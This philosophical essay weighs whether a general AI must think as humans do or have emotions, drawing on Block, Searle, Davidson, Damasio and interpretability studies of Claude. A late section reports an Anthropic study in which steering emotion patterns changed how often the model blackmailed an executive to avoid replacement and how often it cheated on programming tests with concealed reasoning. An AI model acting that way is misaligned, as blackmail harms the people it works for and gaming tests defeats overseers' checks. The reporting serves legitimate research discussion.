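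*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, contends that the machine's use of language, rather than the process inside it, shows that it is not intelligent. Some questions seem to support this, since nobody could store a correct answer in advance to "What was in the news this morning?" But a person can be intelligent without having heard the news, and the programmers could model the machine's replies on a castaway who has heard none for twenty-five years. As long as the judge has only a typed conversation to go on, the machine can always imitate somebody with a good excuse for not knowing the answer.

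### Martians and adding machines

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, but he does not think the system must work as we do. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and only later discover that their minds process information quite differently from ours. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide they had never been intelligent.

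The table shows that at least one kind of process is not intelligent. The necessity claim requires showing that only the human kind is intelligent, and ruling out one other kind does not show that.

Block cannot say exactly what the table lacks. He suggests that intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) raises a similar problem for Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that current language models are generally intelligent. Feser agrees that intelligence need not always look as it does in humans, but this would not be an adequate defence of a claim that a stone is intelligent. He therefore asks how far something can depart from the human pattern and still count as intelligent.

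*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) offers a test of competence that doesn't depend on similarity to humans. For example, a system that has learned a general method for addition is competent at it, even if no human adds that way. A system that only looks up answers in a huge stored list is not, because it can do nothing with a sum that isn't on the list. Competence therefore depends on how widely the system's method applies. A stone fails this test because it has no method, and Block's table fails because each entry works for only one conversation.

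### The Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) makes a broader argument than the one about Block's table, because it covers every possible computer program. Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He looks up the characters by shape, copies out the ones the rules prescribe, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle does everything a computer running the program would do, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program.

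The main reply to Searle is that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. The man plays the part of a computer's processor, and nobody thinks that a processor understands Chinese by itself. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply object that the memorised program might support a second mind that understands Chinese, to which the man has no access.

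The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that the story makes its conclusion seem obvious by leaving out most of what such a program would need, such as memory and a vast knowledge of the world. We picture a man with a few slips of paper, so it seems absurd that understanding could arise. People who already think a program could understand are rarely persuaded by the story, and neither side has found a way to check what, if anything, the whole system understands.

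Even if Searle is right, a thinking machine need not be human-like. He allowed that Martians might have thoughts even if their brains were made of different stuff, and compared the question to whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll. He required a thinking system to have the same causal powers as a brain, but something very unlike a brain might have them. A program that imitated human thought step by step would not meet this requirement, because it would still be only a program.

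Feser applies the argument to language models, which he compares with stage magicians. A magician's tricks are not real magic, however well they work, because we know the methods are ordinary. Similarly, he says, a program responds only to the physical properties of words, so it can simulate understanding but never have it. This assumes the point in dispute. We know that sleight of hand can't produce real magic, but nobody has shown that a physical process can't produce understanding. Neurons also respond to the physical and chemical properties of the signals they receive. Feser can answer that the human intellect involves more than neurons, a traditional view he defends elsewhere, but then his case against machines depends on that view.

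### Maudlin's argument from our own case

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, responding to Chen and colleagues on Daily Nous, argued that we never judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour alone. We first understand intelligence from what we ourselves do when we work something out, and we credit others with it when we have good reason to think they are doing something "appropriately similar". We can reasonably take another person's clever answer as a sign of intelligence because we know that the person has a normal human brain and isn't secretly using a phone.

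We know that a computer, unlike a person, was built by a large team of engineers and never grew up or went to school. Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough if she knows that people have worked hard to make convincing imitations. He says that demanding more of a machine than of a person isn't bias, because a good inference takes account of everything one knows.

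This is persuasive as an account of evidence. A teacher who reads a good essay written in an examination hall can draw a conclusion about the student that she couldn't draw from the same essay written at home. The account also answers the claim by Chen and colleagues that consistency requires us to treat machines as we treat other people, because we know far more from our own case about how people work than we can learn about how a machine works by reading what it has written.

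But Maudlin is defending the evidence claim, that resemblance to humans is a reason to believe a system is intelligent. He would find the inference to intelligence more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. Such an alien could still think very differently from us, and we would mainly learn from its evolution that nobody designed it to look clever. When another commenter asked whether a system that worked very differently from people could perform well enough to count as intelligent, Maudlin replied that output alone would never settle it. His reply leaves open whether output together with knowledge of how the system works could settle it.

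A stronger argument for the necessity claim starts from how words get their meaning. On a view Block takes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a word like "water" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples we first applied it to. So a liquid that isn't H₂O isn't water, even if it looks and tastes like water. If "intelligence" works the same way, and our samples are all human, then a machine with a different inner nature might not be intelligent, however well it performs.

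Block considers this view himself, but cautions that the samples fix the word to some underlying nature without telling us how broad that nature is. It could be the exact way that human brains process information or something more general that human brains share with other systems. The word "eye" is an example of the broader case. Humans presumably first used it for the eyes of people and familiar animals. The octopus eye evolved separately and has no blind spot, because its nerve fibres run behind the light-sensitive cells instead of in front of them as in human eyes. Biologists still call it an eye because it forms an image and guides the animal. Whether intelligence is more like water or more like eyes depends on what researchers discover about it.

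### The letters to *Nature*

Alfredo Vannacci's short letter *AI and the human mind* (*Nature*, April 2026) is one of several replies to Chen and colleagues. Vannacci objects that they compare people and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. He argues that only the human mind is one. In his view, we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation for what they do, whereas statistical optimisation of next-word predictions is already a sufficient explanation for what a language model does. Showing that a language model was intelligent would therefore require evidence that this mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

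This sets a standard that nothing could meet. If neuroscientists one day worked out fully how the brain produces speech and reasoning, its mechanism would account for human behaviour too, and nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. An explanation of how a system works may also explain how it is intelligent.

Vannacci also relies on an explanation that probably no one has. "Predicting the next word" describes what engineers trained a model to do, not how the model does it, just as "trying to win" does not explain how somebody plays chess. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding "why we were successful". In his longer Italian article, *Intelligenza umana e LLM* ("Human intelligence and LLMs"), Vannacci replies that a system whose design and purpose we know is complex but not mysterious.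 Even if he is right, we can know a system's design without knowing which methods it has learned.

A second letter came from Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also published a longer version. They argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that similar behaviour can come from fundamentally different processes. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then do it with pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly beyond the task they trained on. Similarly, a model's high test score may not show that it will cope when conditions change.

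The argument by Quattrociocchi and colleagues is about reliability, and it doesn't require a machine to think like a person. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition, which ignores how an agent works inside, as the standard that current systems fail to meet. Under that standard, the inner process matters only because it helps predict how a system will perform in unfamiliar conditions. If a very strange process proved reliable, they would have no further objection on these grounds.

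In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors gave another reason to distrust the output of language models. They argued that readers imagine the mind behind a text. People understand each other by imagining what the other person knows and intends, and they do this so automatically that they also do it with text that nobody meant anything by. *LLMorphism* (2026) describes a further step, in which people take similar language as evidence of similar thought. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that engineers optimised the models to produce the signs by which we recognise thinking, so using those signs as a test is circular.

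These are good reasons not to judge a model by how thoughtful it sounds, but they apply much less to results that don't depend on a reader's sympathy. Salvaggio himself points out that computer code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He contrasts this with consoling a lonely person, where the comfort may come largely from what the person reads into the words.

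Chen and colleagues reply to their critics as functionalists. Feser quotes them as calling intelligence "a functional property that can be realized in different substrates". *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* gives a similar reply to critics who deny that the brain is a computer. It argues that even if these critics are right, AGI aims to make something functionally equivalent to a brain, which doesn't require recreating the brain itself.

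Salvaggio describes functionalism as the assumption that whatever consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent, but that is closer to behaviourism. For a functionalist, what a mental state does includes its effects on other mental states, so what happens inside matters. For example, a belief that it is raining combines with a wish to stay dry and leads someone to take an umbrella. Block's table has no inner states that combine in this way, so a functionalist can deny that it thinks. Chen and colleagues' position is weaker when they call intelligence a functional property but rely only on behaviour to detect it, because a functionalist would need to examine what happens inside to be sure.

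### Testing a system unlike ourselves

Before examining a system's internal workings, researchers have to decide what its failure on a test means. Psychologists distinguish *competence*, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. A nervous student may fail an examination on a subject she knows well. Millière and Rathkopf observe that people readily use this distinction to explain away a model's successes but seldom to explain its failures. They suspect anthropocentric bias, and identify two forms of it.

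The first mistake is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something incidental may have caused it. One team found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on harder sentences.

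Another incidental cause is too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a sentence with a missing noun, in which someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars had to get larger jars because the [blank] "were too big". An experimental model that can vary how many steps of internal computation it runs wrongly preferred "jars" after a few steps, but preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

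Defenders of a model risk blaming every failure on something incidental. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a disputed case. Told that ABC changes to ABE, people and models can both work out how MNO should change. When researchers shuffled the alphabet, the models did much worse, and the researchers concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. Researchers can at least check this excuse by giving a model a way to count and seeing whether its performance recovers. If it doesn't, the lack of a general ability is the better explanation.

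Millière and Rathkopf call the second form of bias *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model's success can't be genuine or general if its method is unlike ours. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, since humans are the only undisputed case of thinking with language. But they would use human thought to guide the search for abilities in a machine, without requiring the machine to match it.

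### What researchers have found inside the models

Researchers can now trace some of what happens inside a language model. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. According to *J-Space* (2026), that study found, among other things, that the model reasoned in several hidden steps and planned ahead when writing poetry.

The best-known example is the sum 36 + 59. The model estimated the rough size of the answer and, in parallel, worked out the last digit exactly, using the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. The model had apparently developed its own way of adding during training,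 but learned to explain addition from text that people had written.

People also estimate, and they know that 6 and 9 make 15, but they don't usually do both in parallel and combine the results. The model therefore reached a human-level answer by a method that is not quite human-like. Its false explanation may be more human-like than its method, because people's accounts of their own thinking are also unreliable. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but said they had chosen it for its quality.

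A smaller experiment bears directly on Block's table. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, five hours after nine is two. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, the network first memorised the answers to its training examples. It then developed a general method, but the memorised answers interfered with it for a while. The network did well on sums it had not seen only after it had cleared those answers away. The general method treated numbers as angles and used trigonometry to add them by rotation. Few people would add that way, but unlike a table, the method works for sums that nobody stored.

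Other evidence points to a closer resemblance. We are unaware of most of the human brain's work, such as controlling posture or recognising letters. According to *global workspace theory*, a small part of the brain's information enters a shared workspace, where many other processes can use it. We can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude. They developed the *Jacobian lens*, named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the lens measures how the model's internal activity affects what it eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts the model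 is ready to put into words, even if it never does.

These concepts form a small part of the model's activity, in a band of its middle layers, and most of its processing goes on outside them. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model could report the concepts, call them up and hold them on request, use them as intermediate steps in silent reasoning, and pass them on to many different later calculations. They argue that this gives the model a functional counterpart of the human workspace. Whether the model is aware of anything is a separate question about felt experience.

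Anthropic was studying its own model, but it asked leading experts to examine the work, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had helped develop the workspace theory of the brain that inspired it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they disclose that they had several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers and that the report changed partly in response to their questions. Their involvement makes it more likely that the comparison with the brain is careful, but it also means that they were not entirely outside the project.

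No engineer designed the workspace into the model. It could have developed because any system that reasons flexibly about many subjects needs a place to bring information together. If so, this part of human thinking may be necessary for general intelligence and would not be specifically human. Alternatively, the model may have learned it from text written by people, whose minds have a workspace. Researchers can't easily separate these explanations by studying models trained on human writing. A capable system that had learned from something else would be much more informative.

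People and language models can agree for different reasons. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a 2025 study, which Quattrociocchi co-wrote, where people and models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to answer confidently even when the material explicitly warned of uncertainty.

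This is a real weakness, and anyone who compared only the final verdicts would have missed it. Ignoring relevant evidence is a weakness whether or not humans do it too. A machine could avoid the problem by handling uncertainty well with a method of its own. Copying the human habit of believing whatever one's friends believe would make it more human-like but worse at the task.

### How strange could a mind be?

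A language model learns from human writing, so it is probably a rather familiar kind of non-human mind. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who has worked on AI since the 1970s, took a much wider view of possible minds in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984). He argued that systems differ in many separate abilities, with neither a single line nor a smooth gradation between things with minds and things without. He thought studying these differences was more useful than arguing over which systems deserve the word "mind".

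Murray Shanahan, who works on AI and robotics, drew a simpler map in his essay *Conscious Exotica* (2016). One axis shows how human-like a being is and the other shows its capacity for consciousness, so the map has a region for beings that are highly conscious and very unlike us. If we replace consciousness with competence, the necessity claim implies that nothing in the region of high competence and low human-likeness can be an AGI.

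Describing a possible kind of mind doesn't show that it could exist, or that we would recognise it if it did. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He had just described a traveller who has mastered the language of a strange country but still can't make sense of its people. He seems to have meant that understanding takes a shared way of life as well as shared words. If he was right, the failure to understand would be ours, since the lion is talking. It might also be only partial, because people who work with lions can tell when one is hungry or about to attack.

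Donald Davidson reached a more radical conclusion in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), that we can make no sense of a language wholly untranslatable into ours. When we interpret a stranger whose language nobody has translated, our only evidence is what the stranger says and does, and in what circumstances. We can't work out what the words mean without assuming something about what the stranger believes, so we have to start by assuming that most of those beliefs are true and reasonable by our own standards. If a hare runs past and the stranger points and says a word, we guess that the word has to do with the hare. If no such assumptions ever make sense of the sounds, Davidson argues, we have no reason to think they are speech.

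One might object that the connection could be indirect: perhaps we can understand the people of Saturn, and they can understand the people of Pluto, although we can't understand the Plutonians ourselves. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. They might tell us so, but if what they then did made no sense to us as translation, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

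Thomas Nagel replies in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson confuses what we can recognise with what can exist. Nagel imagines a world in which nobody ever develops mentally beyond the age of nine. These people could never understand general relativity, and a philosopher among them might argue, as Davidson does, that nothing lies beyond what they could understand. We know that this philosopher would be wrong, and it would be surprising if our own limits were the limits of thought.

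The octopus is a useful case because it is so unlike us. Its last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a simple worm-like creature. Most of its neurons are in its arms, which can do a lot without instructions from the central brain. Yet biologists have watched octopuses in Indonesia carry coconut shell halves across the sea floor and later shelter inside them. The shells are awkward to carry and give little protection on the way, so the octopuses are probably carrying them for later use.

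An octopus therefore doesn't have to think as we do for us to make sense of it. Davidson would have denied that it thinks in the full sense, because he held that only creatures with a language can have beliefs, but that is hard to maintain about an animal that prepares for danger. The octopus shows that flexible, purposeful behaviour can come from a nervous system organised very differently from ours. It doesn't by itself refute the claim that a general intelligence must think as humans do, because most people wouldn't count it as a general intelligence.

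Block's table raises the opposite difficulty. We could interpret everything it printed, since Aunt Bertha's replies make sense, yet it has no thoughts. In a footnote, Block lists Davidson among the philosophers who rejected behaviourism but still held that there can be no mental difference without a difference in behaviour. If the table is possible, being able to interpret a system isn't enough to show that it thinks.

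Suppose that astronomers find a vast cloud near a distant star that gives off complicated radio signals nobody can translate. The cloud moves asteroids, but in no pattern that anyone can connect with a purpose. Nagel is right that it might be thinking, but Davidson is right that we would have no reason to say so, because storms and stars also do complicated things. Suppose instead that the signals are just as unreadable, but whenever a comet of any size is on course to hit the cloud's home planet, the cloud nudges it aside with the least possible effort, and it deals equally well with other threats. We would soon call the cloud intelligent, even with no idea how it reached its decisions, because we would have understood one of its aims and seen that its actions served that aim.

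Nobody can judge a system competent without being able to say what it is competent at, so an AGI could not be as strange as the first cloud, at least to the people who called it an AGI. It could be as strange as the second cloud if its methods kept working on new subjects other than comets.

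## Whether it must have emotions

A cloud that nudges comets away from its home planet behaves as though it were afraid for the planet. Whether it has emotions depends on what the word means, because people use it for at least three things:

- **Recognising emotion** means representing what someone else feels, as a card player does who notices that an opponent is nervous.
- **A functional emotion** is an internal state that steers attention, choice and learning as an emotion does, whether or not any feeling comes with it.
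- **Felt emotion** is the experience itself, such as the way it feels to be frightened.

Recognising emotion is separate from having it. A con artist can read a widow's loneliness accurately without sharing it, and a newborn baby is distressed long before it knows that other people have feelings. An undisputed case of functional emotion without feeling is harder to find, because there is no agreed way to check whether a system feels anything.

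A machine that works among people needs to recognise emotions, because it could not teach, negotiate or write a decent novel without predicting how people react to praise, insults and bad news. But it can know about emotions without having them, just as a vet can tell that a horse is in pain without being in pain. Some intelligent work does not require even this knowledge, since a species that had never met an emotional creature could develop physics without the concept of emotion. The serious arguments that general intelligence requires emotion concern functional and felt emotion.

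### The argument from brain damage

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that good decisions depend on bodily reactions, which he called the *somatic marker hypothesis* ("somatic" means "of the body"). When a choice ends badly, the body reacts, perhaps with a racing heart, and the brain stores a link between the situation and the reaction. A similar situation later revives the reaction as a gut feeling, which steers the person away from the bad option before they work out what is wrong with it. *Unconscious knowledge* adds that the brain often bypasses the body and revives only its own record of the reaction, a shortcut called the "as-if body loop".

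Damasio located these links in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. People with damage there keep average intelligence and memory but decide badly in daily life, according to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*. Damasio once offered such a patient two dates for his next appointment. The man spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each, then calmly accepted the date Damasio chose.

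As an argument that every general intelligence needs emotion, this would run as follows:

1. People with this damage reason normally on tests but decide badly.
2. They decide badly because they lack the emotional signals that mark options as good or bad.
3. So people need such signals to decide well when the outcome is uncertain.
4. A general intelligence must decide well when the outcome is uncertain.
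5. Whatever people need in order to decide well, every general intelligence needs.
6. So every general intelligence needs such signals.

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara led the experiments behind the second premise. The team needed a new test because these patients scored normally on formal tests of planning and self-control, as *Seeing the forest through the trees* explains. In the *Iowa gambling task*, a player starts with $2,000 and turns over 100 cards, choosing each time from one of four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the payoffs, which come to this for every ten cards:

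| Deck | Win on each card | Losses | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to C and D, while the patients went on preferring A and B. Bechara's team also measured tiny changes in sweating. *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* reports that healthy players reacted before they took a card from a risky deck. The patients reacted after wins and losses but, according to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, never developed the warning reaction beforehand.

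### Did the players already know?

In 1997, Bechara and his colleagues reported that healthy players began to choose well before they could explain why, suggesting that bodily reactions such as sweating guided their choices. But the researchers had asked only broad questions, such as what the player knew about the game. Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task in 2004 with more detailed questions, asking players to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, and some knew it before they acted on it. Conscious knowledge could therefore explain their choices, and the sweating might accompany that knowledge rather than lead them to it.

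Maia and McClelland tested only healthy people, so they did not show why the patients failed. But they pointed out that the bad decks look best at first, which could also explain the failures. Deck B pays $100 eight times before its $1,250 loss. Someone who finds it hard to drop a habit that no longer works will do badly here, whatever their gut feelings. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this in 2005 by rearranging the cards so that the losses came early. The patients then did about as well as healthy players.

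The 1997 experiment is still some evidence for Damasio's view that knowledge is not enough to make good decisions. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. Their knowledge did not guide their choices, though the experiment does not establish that this was because they lacked a bodily signal.

Even if Damasio is right about people, the argument depends on the fifth premise, which studies of human patients cannot support. Damage to a brain shows what that brain relied on, but another kind of system may do the same job differently. A simple program could play the gambling task well by keeping a running average for each deck. If it turned over ten cards from each of the four decks, it would break even. If it then kept to the two decks with the better averages, it would win $1,500 on the other 60 cards and finish with $3,500.

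A defender of Damasio could answer that life offers far more than four options, and that something has to rule out most of them quickly. The patient with two dates to choose from certainly lacked such a mechanism. But a machine could narrow its options with stored estimates of their value. One could call such an estimate a somatic marker without a body, but calling it an emotion would be a stretch. Williams (2026) observes in *Do bots feel bad?* that a cool-headed chess player can track how well a game is going without much pleasure or displeasure.

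The patients are also a problem for the fourth premise, because they can converse, remember, calculate and reason, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Their decisions are evidence that damaged emotion can make an intelligent person less competent, which is a weaker claim than saying that intelligence is impossible without emotion.

### Several goals and not enough time

Herbert Simon gave a different argument in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), which Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher developed in *Why Robots Will Have Emotions* (1981). It starts from the situation of an agent and not from the human brain:

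1. The agent has several goals and cannot pursue them all at once.
2. Its time and computing power are limited, so it cannot keep reviewing every goal.
3. The world changes in ways it cannot foresee, and some changes will not wait.
4. So it needs something that notices urgent changes, interrupts what it is doing and reorders its priorities.
5. A state that does this is a functional emotion.

A cook who smells smoke puts the onions aside at once, without first consulting a list of priorities. A robot cook would need something that interrupted it in the same way. If it only reviewed its goals at fixed intervals, a fire might spread between reviews, and more frequent reviews would leave less time for cooking.

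The first three premises fit any machine people are likely to build, so the argument makes a strong case for states that interrupt and reprioritise. The fifth premise is the weak one, because a laptop will interrupt a film to warn that its battery is low, yet few people would call the laptop anxious.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) hold that an emotion interprets a situation and then reorganises several kinds of processing at once. When a person is afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up, memory favours whatever seems threatening, and the body gets ready to act. The change lasts longer than a reflex but not as long as a mood. They do not think an emotion requires a biological body or conscious feeling. They give the example of a crowd facing a common danger, whose shared attention and decisions can change in the same way even though the crowd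 has no single brain.

A general intelligence may well need changes as broad as these, but Simon's argument does not show that it does. Sloman himself later thought that emotional upheaval could be a by-product of useful mechanisms. He compared it to an overloaded computer that spends most of its time switching between tasks and gets little done. Nobody designs a component to produce that state, but it can occur when a computer runs many tasks.

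The argument gives even less support to the claim that AGI would need the full range of human emotions. Almost any agent that could be harmed would benefit from a state that did part of what fear does. But shame is useful to a creature whose standing depends on what others think of it, and love helps to keep parents with helpless young. A solitary machine that reproduced by copying itself would have no standing to protect and no helpless young to raise. A machine that shared memories with a thousand copies of itself, on the other hand, might need a state with no exact human equivalent, which made it wary of memories from a copy that had gone wrong.

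### Feeling and the living body

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. A living thing has a goal of its own because it will die unless it keeps its temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits, a process called *homeostasis*. In creatures with minds, feelings reflect how well this is going and influence what the creature does next. Man and Damasio therefore propose building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots could be harmed and would have to look after themselves.

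They expect such robots to have something equivalent to feeling and to cope better with a range of environments. Their claim about intelligence is closer to engineering advice than to a strict condition. A machine that looks after itself may well do better in an unpredictable world, but others can do much of the looking after. Engineers do this for the computers in a data centre, and a person who relies on a dialysis machine is no less intelligent for it.

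In *Being You* (2021), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that the brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive, which it does by constantly predicting and adjusting the body's condition. In his view, emotions and moods are how we experience those predictions. He thinks this kind of experience probably depends on being a living creature with something to lose, so a computer that merely processes information probably feels nothing. Seth also insists that intelligence and consciousness are different things. If he is right, a machine could be extremely intelligent and have no feelings at all.

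His argument does not settle whether only living things can feel. Every creature we are sure has feelings is alive, but this may be because evolution is the only process that has produced feelings so far. Plants also regulate themselves to stay alive, and most people doubt that they feel anything, so this kind of self-regulation is apparently not enough for feeling.

### Emotion patterns in Claude

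Language models often write as if they had emotions, and researchers have begun to look for what produces this. The most detailed study is Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study by Anthropic of its own model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It went in four steps:

1. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, and the model wrote 1,200 short stories for each, about a character who had that emotion. The stories could not use the word itself.
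2. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity. By averaging the activity for one emotion and subtracting the average across emotions, they found a pattern characteristic of it, which they called an *emotion vector*.
3. They measured how strongly each pattern appeared when the model dealt with other material.
4. They strengthened or weakened a pattern while the model was working, a technique called *steering*, to see whether its behaviour changed.

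The patterns responded to meaning and not just to emotional words. In one test from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a user mentions taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. As the researchers raised the dose to a dangerous level and changed nothing else, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker. The patterns were also arranged much as psychologists find emotions arranged in people. They differed mainly in whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant, and this difference correlated strongly with human ratings (0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

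Steering changed the model's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, then rated each activity with the chess rating system. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by an average of 303.

The largest effects came in two tests of misconduct. In one, the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In the other, it has to write programs that pass tests no honest solution could satisfy.

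| Test | Pattern altered | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | None | 22% |
| Blackmail | "Desperate" strengthened | 72% |
| Blackmail | "Calm" weakened | 66% |
| Blackmail | "Desperate" weakened, or "calm" strengthened | 0% |
| Cheating on the programs | "Desperate" strongly weakened | About 5% |
| Cheating on the programs | "Desperate" strongly strengthened | About 70% |

The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model, because the finished one too often recognised that it was in a test. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail rarer, so the effect does not simply depend on whether an emotion is pleasant. Moderate anger made blackmail more common, but with extreme anger the model told the whole company about the affair and could no longer use it as a threat. In one programming task, strengthening "desperate" led the model to cheat, but its written reasoning stayed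 composed and did not reveal the cause.

### What kind of emotion the patterns are

The results show that Claude represents emotions and that these representations affect what it does. Sofroniew and colleagues call this "functional emotions", which they define as patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on people under the influence of an emotion. This definition would exclude a machine's alarm state that was highly effective but unlike any human emotion. The broader definition at the start of this section would include it if it guided the machine's attention, choice and learning. The steering experiments provide good evidence about choice but much less about attention and learning.

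Goldenberg and Gross make this gap their main objection. They say that the patterns change what the model produces but don't reorganise how it processes information, the way fear does when it narrows attention. The study did not demonstrate such a change, but it did not test thoroughly for one either. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering emotions also affects reasoning and behaviour over many steps, and that certain emotions improve a model's performance. This suggests that the influence goes beyond tone, though not necessarily that it is the broad reorganisation Goldenberg and Gross mean.

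Another of their objections is less convincing. They note that the same human emotion produces different brain activity in different people and on different occasions, and argue that Claude's consistent patterns therefore look more like concepts of emotion than emotions. The patterns may be concepts, but their consistency is poor evidence of that. A machine could have a single reliable alarm state that did everything fear does, and it would differ from us only in having a more uniform mechanism.

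The patterns do not belong to Claude in particular, which is a better reason for caution. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses the same ones for its own replies, for the user and for characters in stories. The researchers also did not find a lasting emotional state. The patterns mostly follow whatever emotion matters to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. However, a language model can look back at earlier text, so it may be able to recover an emotion when it is relevant instead of maintaining it throughout.

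Williams compares the patterns to an actor's understanding of a character in pain, which guides the performance although the actor is not in pain. He would tell such understanding from actual feeling by looking for effects that pleasant and unpleasant states have in animals. An animal in a bad state tends to treat an ambiguous signal as a bad one, and a person with a headache may take a pill to change the feeling itself. Williams finds that neither Anthropic's study nor two others he reviewed tested for these effects.

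One of those other studies gave models a way to end a conversation. The models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they rated as less happy, which looks like escape from something unpleasant. But Williams points out that a model may have learned which subjects are inappropriate, which could explain both the ratings and the exits. The remaining study used rewards and penalties to train a small model to find its way through a maze, and found a pattern that tracked success in the maze and on unrelated problems. Williams thinks such a pattern could track progress towards a goal, as the chess player does, without being anything like pleasure.

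Emotion patterns in a model also don't show that it has general intelligence. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked in the expected direction in all nine models tested, including GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards and that nobody considers an AGI.

Like the workspace in Claude, the emotion patterns may come from the human writing that models learn from, so they are weak evidence about what intelligence needs. Representing anger helps a model predict what an angry customer will write next. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated part of Anthropic's work, this time on a model trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. The division between pleasant and unpleasant emotions appeared again and correlated at 0.72 with human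 ratings. The division between intense and mild emotions was less stable, and Hollowell did not count it as replicated.

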